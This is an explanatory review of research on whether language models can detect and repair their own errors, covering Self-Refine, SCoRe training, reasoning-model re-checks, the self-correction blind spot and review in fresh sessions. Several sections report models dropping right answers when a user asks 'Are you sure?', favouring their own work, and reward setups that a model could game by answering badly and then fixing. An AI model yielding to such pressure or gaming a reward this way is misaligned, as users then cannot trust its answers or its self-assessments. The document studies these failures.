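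The gain on GPQA looks less impressive given the baseline of 18.6%. Random guessing would score 25%, since GPQA questions normally have four options. The low baseline suggests that many first answers failed for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. The baseline prompt did little more than specify the answer format, whereas the Self-Refine prompts opened with worked examples. This is close to the kind of comparison that Kamoi and colleagues call unfair.

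*The Calibration Floor* (2026) shows how much unreadable answers can distort the measured effect of revision. It tested the same models on the same tasks with two sets of prompts. With one set, revisions often broke off before stating an answer that the scoring program could read, so revision seemed to do harm. With the other set, most of the unreadable answers were first attempts, so revision seemed to help because it gave the model a second chance to produce a readable answer. The models' ability to find mistakes was the same in both cases.

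Tie and colleagues collected right and wrong answers from several models and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise them with chain-of-verification, in which the model writes questions about the answer, answers them separately, and then revises. Claude corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. At these rates, revision raises accuracy for any model that starts below about 84%.

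The benefit would depend heavily on the task. If Claude revised its own answers at the rates measured for each set, its score on GPQA would rise by about 19 points, from a baseline of 32.3%. The gain would be about a quarter of a point on a set of algebra questions, where it started at 81.3%, and on HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that combine several facts, where it started at 88.3%. Claude repaired a larger share of its wrong answers on these two sets than on GPQA, but it had few to repair. Having few errors to repair may also help to explain why DeepSeek-V3, which had some of the highest baselines in the study, gained very little from most methods. Tie and colleagues suggest that its training had already built some correction into its first answers.

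#### Whether stronger models repair fewer of their errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured detection and repair separately on 500 of the more complex problems from a set of school mathematics questions. Each model judged its wrong solutions in one test and tried to correct them in another.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors detected | Errors repaired | Errors repaired with a hint |
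|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 137 of 168 | 45 of 168 | 26 of 168 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 | 43 of 148 | 19 of 148 |

The most accurate model, DeepSeek-Chat, repaired the smallest share of its errors, 17% compared with 27% and 29% for the two weaker models. Li proposes that strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weak models make more calculation errors. This is plausible, since a strong model's remaining errors are the ones its usual methods didn't prevent. But the evidence is weak, because the models classified their own errors and DeepSeek-Chat made only 30. Its true repair rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the rates of both weaker models.

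Claude 3 Haiku repaired almost three times as many errors as it detected. It had judged most of its wrong solutions correct, but when prompted to check each step and correct any errors, it reworked the problem and sometimes reached a better answer. A model can therefore repair an error without detecting it, just as the child who made a slip can fix it by starting again.

The detection rates are hard to interpret because Li tested the models only on their wrong answers. A model that called every solution incorrect would score 100%. GPT-3.5's rate of 82% could reflect real detection or a tendency to call solutions incorrect, and there is no way to tell which without its verdicts on right answers.

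Li reports that hints about an error's location hurt all the models, but DeepSeek-Chat repaired more errors with a hint than without one. The two models that got worse, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, had generated their hints themselves. PaLM 2 benefited from locations that people had marked correctly, so a likely explanation is that the two models' hints pointed to the wrong step.

#### Knowing that an answer is wrong and still failing to fix it

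Some wrong solutions contain no false statement. Hegde gives an example from Llama-2-7B-chat. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three and bakes with four, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4 to get 41, and doubled that to get $82. The right answer is $18. Every line of the arithmetic is correct, but the model should not have multiplied 16 by 3. Two thirds of the model's wrong solutions contained no false equation.

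Hegde trained a separate program to flag suspicious solutions, then had the model retry them with a diagnosis of what had probably gone wrong. The model had initially solved 367 of 1,319 problems. The program flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong. The retries repaired 58 of the wrong answers but spoiled 50 of the 67 right ones, for a net gain of eight. The flags were right 87.6% of the time, just above the 85.9% at which repaired and spoiled answers would have cancelled out. A perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained only about 66 problems, because the model could repair just 12.3% of the flagged errors.

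Llama-2-7B-chat had more trouble repairing errors than detecting them, the reverse of what Tyen and colleagues concluded about PaLM 2. The tasks may account for much of the difference. Sorting words is a mechanical procedure in which one bad step can ruin an otherwise good solution, so rewriting that step may be enough. When a solution follows the wrong plan, the model has to start again on a problem it has just got wrong. Llama-2-7B-chat is also a small model from 2023, and stronger models should be able to repair more.

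Other results also show that accurate feedback is often not enough. When Huang and colleagues sent GPT-3.5's wrong answers in mathematics back for revision, two rounds fixed only about 35% of them. GPT-4 fixed 10 of 51 wrong answers to HotpotQA questions, which it had to answer from memory. It may not have known the other answers. PaLM 2 often repeated a faulty step when it had to replace it, so Tyen and colleagues allowed up to eight attempts. A model that is correctly told it is wrong can still be likely to give the same answer, because its weights and most of the input are unchanged.

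Hegde also tried a check that needs neither the true answer nor a judge. The check changes one number in the question and applies the steps of the written solution to the new number. The model then answers the changed question from scratch, and a mismatch between the two results casts doubt on the original solution. For example, if Janet charged $5 an egg, the original steps would give $205, but the model answered $450. When the two results matched, the original answer was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% for all the solutions Hegde could test this way. The check misses an error if the model misreads both versions of the question in the same way, and it also cast doubt on 45.5% of the correct solutions.

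### Training a model to correct itself

A developer who has the correct answers during training can use them to teach a model to revise well without them later. One obvious method is to collect cases in which a model corrected a wrong answer and train it to imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash and found two problems. Some of the resulting models learned to leave nearly every answer unchanged. Others got better at correcting the answers in the training data but worse at correcting their own new answers, because training had changed the mistakes they made.

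Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem, because the model practises on attempts it has just made. But rewarding only the right answer on the second attempt did not teach the model to correct itself. A model can earn that reward by answering badly and then fixing the answer, or by answering well at once and repeating the answer. Answering well at once works just as well on the training problems, and the models drifted towards it. Both attempts improved, but the gain from the first attempt to the second did not grow.

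Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, works in two stages. The first rewards good second attempts while holding the first attempts close to what the original model would have written, so that the model can't succeed just by answering better at once. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second,

$$\alpha\,(z_2 - z_1),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong, and $\alpha$ is a positive number. If $\alpha$ is 2, for instance, the second attempt earns 3 for repairing an error, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for leaving an error, and −2 for spoiling a right answer.

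The table shows the results on new problems. The last two columns are shares of all problems, so each gain is the difference between them.

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Mathematics, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Programming, original | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
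| Programming, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

In mathematics, revising answers lowered the original model's score by 11.2 points but raised the trained model's by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The original model spoiled 30% of its right answers, while the trained model spoiled 2%. This may be partly because the trained model was better at resisting a leading prompt, which began with "There might be an error in the solution above". In programming, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers, though the test had only 164 problems.

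SCoRe also did well against other methods that were allowed the same number of responses, the comparison Huang and colleagues had recommended. With 32 solutions per problem, taking the most common answer raised accuracy in mathematics by 7.4 points. Using 16 first attempts and one correction of each raised it by 10.5 points.

*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) reports a larger effect on repair from a different method, training a model on its successful attempts. On science questions, the chance that one small model followed a wrong attempt with a right one rose from about 29% to 51%. On a programming task, the same method lowered another model's repair rate. The attempts in that study come with feedback, so the results are better evidence about repair than about detection.

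#### How rewarding the final answer can produce re-checking

A common way to train reasoning models is to reward only the final answer. This can still teach a model to check its work. Suppose it writes that 17 + 26 = 33, adds "wait", works the sum out again as 43, and finishes correctly. The reward strengthens everything in the trace that led to the right answer, including the "wait". If traces with checks reach the right answer more often than traces without them, the model will check more.

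Reinforcement learning can strengthen self-checking only if the model sometimes checks its work before training begins. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, describe reinforcement learning as scaling up a behaviour that models already show occasionally. It also strengthens useless checks, because a model that gets a sum right and then redoes it three times still earns the full reward for its final answer.

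A developer can also train a model to solve problems and verify its solutions at the same time, with one reward for a right answer and another for correctly judging whether the answer is right. A model that fails a problem can then still get the second reward by rejecting its solution, so the training directly rewards detecting errors. The verdicts need careful balancing, though, because if 95% of the solutions are right, a model that approves everything will get 95% of the reward for verdicts.

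### Whether reasoning models' re-checks change anything

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each model on five sets of mathematics problems and used another model to find every point where a trace reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the later passages ended with the same answer or with another right one. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These passages took up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

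In a smaller set of cases, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit. Checking after the first answer corrected five of DeepSeek-R1's answers, but all five corrections were changes of format. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones. In many traces, the model started again after a failed attempt without identifying what had gone wrong.

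Long and colleagues studied checks throughout the trace, including those before the first answer. They used GPT-5 to label passages where a model re-checked an earlier step. About 85% to 95% of these re-checks confirmed the step. The models reflected more on an easier set of problems than on harder ones, which suggests they often check when there is little reason for doubt. When the researchers interrupted re-checks that seemed unnecessary based on past experience, the models wrote up to 20% less text with about the same accuracy.

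Even a perfect check would confirm most of a model's steps if most were already right, so these percentages don't show that the checks fail to find errors. If a model first gets 90% of its answers right and checking raises that to 92%, it has repaired at least a fifth of its errors, even though nearly all its checks changed nothing. At the rates Long and colleagues found, 20 re-checks in a trace would correct between one and three steps. Measuring detection requires knowing how often a check of a wrong step finds the error. One way is to insert a mistake into a trace and see whether the model recovers, although an inserted mistake may be easier or harder to notice than one of the model's own.

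Kang and colleagues also tested what a model learns from traces full of checks. They took long traces that reached the right answer several times and cut them off at different points, from the first time they reached it to the sixth. Then they trained two ordinary models on each version, with the same total amount of text. Models trained on the traces with the most re-checking were about four points more accurate than those trained on the traces with the least. Almost all of this gain came from better first answers, and corrections after the first answer contributed only 0.3 points.

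### How far the conclusion of 2023 survives

Huang and colleagues concluded that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside help. That is no longer true of all language models. A model trained with SCoRe corrected more answers than it spoiled, with no outside information during testing, and Gemma 3 27B improved its trivia answers without being specially trained to do so. Bohnet and colleagues found another exception in block-stacking plans, though that task has explicit rules to check against.

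The conclusion is better supported as a warning about asking an ordinary model to recheck its answer. The gains still depend on the prompt, the task and the starting accuracy, and some disappear under a fair comparison. Most of the studies since then have used models much weaker than the best of late 2026, so they don't show how often the best models change a right answer to a wrong one or correct a wrong one.

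Huang and colleagues' explanation, that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning", now looks too strong. Models detect some of their errors, but even informative flags may not raise accuracy if the model also flags right answers or can't repair wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues also asked why a model that could correct itself would not give the right answer at once. The training experiments suggest that models partly learn to give the right answer at once. Plain reinforcement learning improved the first attempt as well as the second, and training on traces full of re-checking mainly improved first answers. Successful training might therefore produce only a small gain from later checks, even in a model that can check its work. A model may also do some of its checking earlier in the trace, correcting a step before it has given any answer to compare with the final one.

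## Whether models judge their own answers differently from the same answers given by someone else

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the information to see that the answer is wrong, or it may have that information but not use it because the answer is its own. Similarly, someone who can't spell "accommodate" will miss a misspelling of it in anyone's letter, while someone who can spell it but skims their own letters will miss it only in those. To tell which problem a model has, one can present the same wrong answer both as the model's own and as someone else's.

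### The same error in the user's text and in the model's

Tsui (2025) ran this test on language models in *Self-Correction Bench*. In the simplest case, the question is 1 + 1, and Tsui put "The answer is 3" either after the question in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had written it. In Tsui's example, the model pointed out the mistake when it was in the user's message, but when it was in the model's own reply, the model ended the reply there.

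The test contains 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a mistake planted in the working, and 448 problems with mistakes that a language model had really made. Tsui counted how often each model still reached the right final answer. If $a_{\text{own}}$ is that share when the error is in the model's reply, and $a_{\text{user}}$ is the share when the same error is in the user's message, the blind spot is

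$$1 - \frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}}.$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message but only 40% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 50%. Across 14 openly available non-reasoning models, the average blind spot was 64.5%.

The blind spot compares how often a model recovers from its own errors with how often it recovers from the user's. It doesn't measure the share of errors the model misses. A model that recovers from 10% of the user's errors and 5% of its own has a blind spot of 50%, although it misses at least 90% of the errors in both cases.

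The comparison is still strong evidence that models can detect their own errors. The weights, the question and the error are the same in both versions, so a model that corrects the user's "3" has what it needs to reject the "3" in its own reply. Argument A doesn't predict the difference either, because a check that used only the ratings for the answer to 1 + 1 would reject 3 wherever it appeared.

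However, the two versions differ in more than who seems to have made the mistake. When the error is in the user's message, the model begins a new reply, and replies often address what the other person said. When the error is in the model's own reply, the model continues a text that may already look finished, and nobody has asked it to check anything. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two factors, so he describes the effect as one of conversational role instead of authorship.

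### Prompting a correction with one word

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. The text still presented the error as the model's own, so the models could correct it without its being attributed to someone else, as long as the preceding text made a correction likely to come next.

With "Wait", DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, almost the same as the 91% for DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model. But every item in the test contained an error, so these figures don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

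Tsui traces the blind spot to chat models' training examples. In five ordinary training collections, at least three quarters of the examples contained no word or phrase such as "Wait", "However" or "Hold on". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. A model trained on polished answers gets few examples of a mistake followed by a correction. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some recovered slightly more often from errors in their own replies than from the same errors given by someone else.

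To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, which reduced its average blind spot by 76.0%. On the school mathematics problems, the blind spot was 97.1% before training, so the model had recovered from at most 2.9% of the errors in its own replies. After training, it recovered from 36.3%. The reduction therefore can't be explained by the model getting worse at correcting users, which would also shrink the blind spot because it is a ratio. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so they probably taught the model to use what it already knew rather than teaching it much arithmetic.

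In two small models, Tsui also found a pattern in the activations that distinguished an error in the model's reply from the same error in the user's message. When Tsui subtracted this pattern while the model processed the error in its own reply, the model corrected more errors. Subtracting a random pattern of the same size generally made little difference. Adding "Wait" barely changed the activations along this pattern, so it seems to prompt corrections mostly through a different mechanism.

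### Whether the chat format causes the failure

A chat program gives a model the whole conversation as one long text, with labels that separate the developer's instructions, the user's messages, tool output and the model's own words. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that these labels cause much of models' failure to correct themselves. They think models learn in training to respond to claims under the other labels, but get little practice at picking out and rejecting a claim in their own reasoning.

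Researchers planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit it. In some conditions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, as a calculator's output, or as an entry labelled "memory" in the system's part of the conversation. A response counted as a correction only if it explicitly identified the claim as wrong. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these placements significantly raised the correction rate, and the best placement raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points.

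The gain probably did not come only from the repetition hinting at where the error was. When the researchers repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, the correction rate rose by only 6.7 points. Telling the model that its reasoning might contain errors, without repeating the claim, did not help.

However, the effect depends on more than the official role. Qwen2.5-72B corrected 16.7% of the errors when the claim appeared only in its reasoning, and 70.0% when the system's part repeated it under the label "memory". Replacing "memory" with the meaningless label "xqzy" in the same role lowered the rate to 30.0%, slightly below the rate with plain brackets around the claim. So the meaning of the word "memory" mattered a great deal.

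These models often reached the right answer anyway, which is a bigger problem for the claim that they fail to self-correct. The table gives results for two models on 30 mathematics problems each.

| Model | Where the wrong claim appeared | Said the claim was wrong | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Its reasoning only | 16.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Also in a user's message | 43.3% | 86.7% |
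| Qwen2.5-72B | Also under "memory" | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Its reasoning only | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Also in a user's message | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Also under "memory" | 86.7% | 56.7% |

When the error was only in its reasoning, Llama never said the claim was wrong, yet it got 70% of the final answers right. It often worked out the right value again and used it without comment. None of the changes in final accuracy were statistically significant, and Llama was least accurate in the condition where it flagged the most errors.

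Relabelling the claim therefore mainly changed whether the models reported the error. Reporting it helps someone who relies on the intermediate steps, but it doesn't mean the models had been unable to tell that 96 was wrong. The correction rates also reveal little about how common the problem is, because the researchers kept only problems on which the model had failed to flag the error before they asked for an audit. Chen and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 flagged the error every time in a small test, wherever it appeared.

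### How a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

In these experiments, the researchers wrote the wrong claims. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) examines how models treat answers they actually gave. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model related to the one in the trivia experiment, chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice.

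They then asked the question again and added advice that they attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy ranging from 50% to 100%. The other model did not exist, so the researchers could make the advice match Gemma's first answer, contradict it or give no answer. In some conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in others the researchers replaced it with "xx".

Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it could not. When it could see the answer and received no advice, Gemma never changed it. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on average, which was unjustified because the answer gave Gemma no new information about the city.

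Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer without processing the question again. They asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers, but only 8.8% of the right answers it had given itself. So it was processing the question again, and on an easy question it could usually reject a wrong answer that the conversation presented as its own.

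In another control, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it could see it and 31.3% when it couldn't, a difference that was not significant. Seeing an answer therefore made Gemma less likely to change it only when the answer was presented as its own.

Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability $p$ of being right, and an adviser who is right with probability $a$ chooses the other option. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model's answer is right should become

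$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}.$$

If $p$ is 0.75 and $a$ is 0.70, the result is about 0.56. The model should be less confident but keep its answer.

When Gemma could not see its first answer, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as the theorem warrants. In the example, its confidence would fall by about 0.48 instead of 0.19, from 0.75 to 0.27, and it would switch to the other answer. When Gemma could see its first answer, the advice still had about twice the warranted effect, but seeing the answer added about 0.21 to its confidence. In the example, its confidence would end up at roughly 0.75 − 0.38 + 0.21 = 0.58, so it would keep its answer.

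The same model can be both stubborn and easily swayed because seeing its own answer raises its confidence too much and an objection lowers it too much. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. A general tendency to defer to others would not explain this pattern, because advice that agreed with Gemma had only about 1.1 times the warranted effect when Gemma's answer was hidden.

Opposing advice could change Gemma's answer even when the advice carried no information. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer and its confidence was below about 0.77, it usually switched to the choice of an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss on a question with two options. GPT-4o also showed both biases, so they are not unique to Gemma.

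### Changing an answer after "Are you sure?"

If worthless advice can change a model's answer, a changed answer doesn't prove that the model has found an error, and neither does a change after a user asks "Are you sure?" In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested four models on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, then challenged their answers with "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" Some models abandoned correct answers under this pressure, while others strongly resisted it. The paper also describes the earlier FlipFlop experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues, in which such challenges often led models to change their answers and lowered their overall accuracy.

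Saadat and Nemzer distinguish changes that correct an error from changes that spoil a right answer. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and, when challenged, changes 30% of its answers at random. It will abandon 6 of its 20 wrong answers and 24 of its 80 right ones. Wrong answers make up 20% of those it abandons, the same as their share of all its answers, so the changes don't help identify which answers were wrong. A user who challenged only the wrong answers might still think the model had found nearly a third of its errors.

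Even if a model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, the user might have supplied the evidence of a mistake. People probably ask "Are you sure?" more often when an answer is wrong, so the question itself is a reason to doubt the answer. A model may therefore change its answer without having found anything wrong with it. Training can strengthen this tendency if the people who rate answers prefer an apology to a firm defence.

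Saadat and Nemzer go further and claim that a model has no internal confidence to draw on when a user challenges it. The experiments on trivia answers contradict this, since Gemma's activations contained information that affected its later verdicts. But a model with such information may still base its reply mainly on the user's apparent disapproval.

*DoubtBench* (Ahuja, Dwivedi and Kurmi, 2026) found that adding wording about self-doubt to an instruction to check the answer made little difference to accuracy. Six small models received each version of the instruction before answering, so they had no earlier answer to defend. Across 6,400 tasks, the added wording improved accuracy for three models and reduced it for the other three, with changes ranging from −1.43 to +2.59 percentage points.

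### People who reject their own arguments

People can also judge an argument differently depending on whose it seems to be. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) asked participants to choose and explain an answer to each of five short logic problems. The participants then saw the problems again with answers and arguments that supposedly came from other people. For one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and falsely told the participant that they had originally chosen a different answer.

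About half the participants later said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The rest rejected their own arguments 56% of the time in one experiment and 58% in the other. They rejected invalid arguments (66% and 69%) more often than valid ones (41% and 43%), so they weren't simply being harsh.

The second experiment also tested how critical people were while writing their arguments. Participants gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. Those who later missed the switch changed 24% of their valid answers to the problem and 20% of their invalid ones. Writing an argument did not help them tell valid answers from invalid ones, but seeing the same argument presented as someone else's did.

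The participants believed that someone else had written the argument, but they also believed that they had chosen a different answer, so they may have been more critical partly because they disagreed with the conclusion. If their original answer was wrong, the researchers attributed the right one to them, so they could become right just by sticking to it. In the first experiment, the share of valid answers rose from 41% to 62%. If participants had rejected valid and invalid arguments at the same rate of 56%, the share would still have risen to about 51%. So roughly half of the improvement could have happened even if participants couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones.

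*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine article about the study, raises the sceptical possibility that participants who missed the switch did not pay much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Participants who had answered correctly were more likely to notice the switch, which fits this reading.

Even so, the people who rejected their own invalid arguments had not learned more logic between the two stages. They could see a fault they had missed when they wrote the argument. Argument A compares models with a person who can find errors by checking, but such a person may also check their own work less critically than someone else's.

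### Whether a fresh session gives an independent check

A user can keep a model from treating an answer as its own by pasting the answer into a new conversation, where the model reviews it without seeing the instructions and reasoning that produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models tended to rate their own code as more correct in the conversation where they wrote it than in a new one.

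A model that rates its own answers higher may still catch the errors in them, so it also matters whether a fresh session finds more mistakes. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under different conditions. The table shows the share of planted errors it found, the share of its reported errors that matched a planted one, and F1, which combines the two and is high only when both are.

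| Review | Planted errors found | Reports that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session that also sees the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single one. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but Song withdrew that claim after excluding a run of same-session reviews whose records could not be confirmed as the model's own output.

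The remaining comparison is also confounded, because the model wrote its fresh-session reviews in English and its same-session reviews in Korean, the language of the texts. The method for matching its reports to the planted errors compared keywords with Korean descriptions, which may have put the English reviews at a disadvantage.

In every condition, the reviews missed more than 70% of the planted errors. A fresh session removes the earlier conversation but not the weights, so a misconception learned in training remains. If the original error was a slip in reasoning, a fresh session can provide some independence because the reviewer does not have to start from that slip, but the model may make it again.

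The best evidence comes from Tsui's test of errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors as external text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The planted errors were easier in an important respect, because a model often knew enough to avoid making them itself. The wrong trivia answers that GPT-4o made up for Gemma to judge are an example.

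The figure of 4.3% to 10.8% is a lower bound on what the models could detect. Tsui measured whether they reached the right answer, so a model that noticed an error but couldn't repair it would get no credit. But if the true rates of detection are close to these figures, hiding who wrote an answer makes little difference to how far a user can trust it. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and a review approves all of those but rejects only 10.8% of the wrong ones. An approved answer would then have a chance of being right of

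$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.892} \approx 0.818.$$

The review would raise the user's confidence from 80% to about 82%. Presenting an answer as someone else's can remove the model's bias in its favour without giving the model any knowledge it lacks. An independent check would also have to catch errors caused by that missing knowledge.
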